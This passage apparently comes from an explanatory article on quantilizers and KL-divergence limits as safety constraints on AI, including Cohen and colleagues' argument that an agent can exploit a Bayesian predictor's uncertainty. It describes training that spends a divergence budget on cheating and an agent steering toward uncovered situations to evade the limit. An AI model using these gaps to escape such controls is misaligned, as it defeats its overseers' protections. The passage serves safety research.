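| Always the highest score | 100% | no fixed limit | at least 9.2 | 100% |

The extra capability comes from whatever estimates the scores. A quantilizer's typical attempt resembles one of the person's best attempts, so it can easily beat the person's average, but it can't find a strategy the person would never use. The safety guarantee only limits how many times riskier the quantilizer can be than the person. A hundredfold increase may be acceptable for a one-in-a-billion risk, but it could turn a 1% risk into a certainty.

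A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker than it appears from these numbers. Best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of 1.8 nats and cheats on 0.16% of attempts, but another policy with the same divergence could cheat on about 26%. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use all the divergence the limit allows on one kind of action. Training that maximises the score under such a limit will use it on cheating if cheating raises the score enough.

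The limits also multiply over time. If a quantilizer chooses each of ten actions separately from the top 1%, a harmful sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely, so the limit gives no useful protection. Choosing complete plans avoids this, but complete plans for a long task are difficult to list and score. Cohen wanted to find out whether quantilizers could work for many actions and with only an approximate human policy. Repeated training has a similar problem. Ten rounds of best-of-16, each measured from the round before, could make a harm about a trillion times as likely, so designers have to measure every round against the original human policy.

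### When the human policy is only an estimate

These calculations all assume that the designers know the human policy. In practice they have a model that learned it from data, and an AI kept close to the model may still behave very differently from the person. Cohen and colleagues show that if the model is a Bayesian predictor, a KL limit no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

A good predictor is unsure about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to many kinds of behaviour. Suppose a real person would take a disastrous action once in a billion times, but the predictor, which has no relevant data, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A quantilizer using the top 1% should take that action at most once in ten million times if it works from the person's true probability, but could take it once in ten times if it works from the predictor's estimate.

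The problem gets worse over many steps. A Bayesian predictor assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the person behaves. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that, in some unprecedented situation, the person would do whatever earns the highest score. The predictor then gives any sequence of actions at least one millionth of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. So an agent that acts exactly as the hypothesis predicts departs from the predictor by at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, in total, whether it takes ten actions or ten thousand.

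The agent incurs most of this penalty at the beginning. After a few strange actions, the predictor assigns a high probability to the actions coming from someone who behaves strangely, so further strange actions add little to the penalty. Averaged over ten thousand words, 13.8 nats is about 0.0014 nats per word, which would look like almost perfect imitation. Collecting more data on ordinary behaviour doesn't solve this, because an agent that benefits from the predictor's uncertainty has a reason to steer towards situations the data doesn't cover.

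This failure requires an agent that is good at finding such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues consider current systems too weak to show it in exactly the form they describe, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. One commenter in an online discussion of their paper was less worried, arguing that an agent that can predict what will be rewarded in a new situation can probably also predict what normal behaviour would look like there. That may often be true, but the penalty depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns, and a cautious predictor still assigns some probability to abnormal behaviour even when it can predict normal behaviour well.

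Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The change affects what an imitator does when it is unsure how a person would act. Suppose three plausible models of the person give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0.01%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average these and take the action about 17% of the time. A cautious imitator uses the lowest figure, because that model might be the correct one. When the models differ too much to leave a clear choice, it asks the person for help.

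This restores a formal limit on how far the imitator can depart from the person, but nobody can yet compute it for a realistic system, so any practical version would have to approximate it. It also gives up some of the speed that made imitation attractive, because a one-hour wait for an answer would be equivalent to more than four days for a copy running at 100 times human speed.
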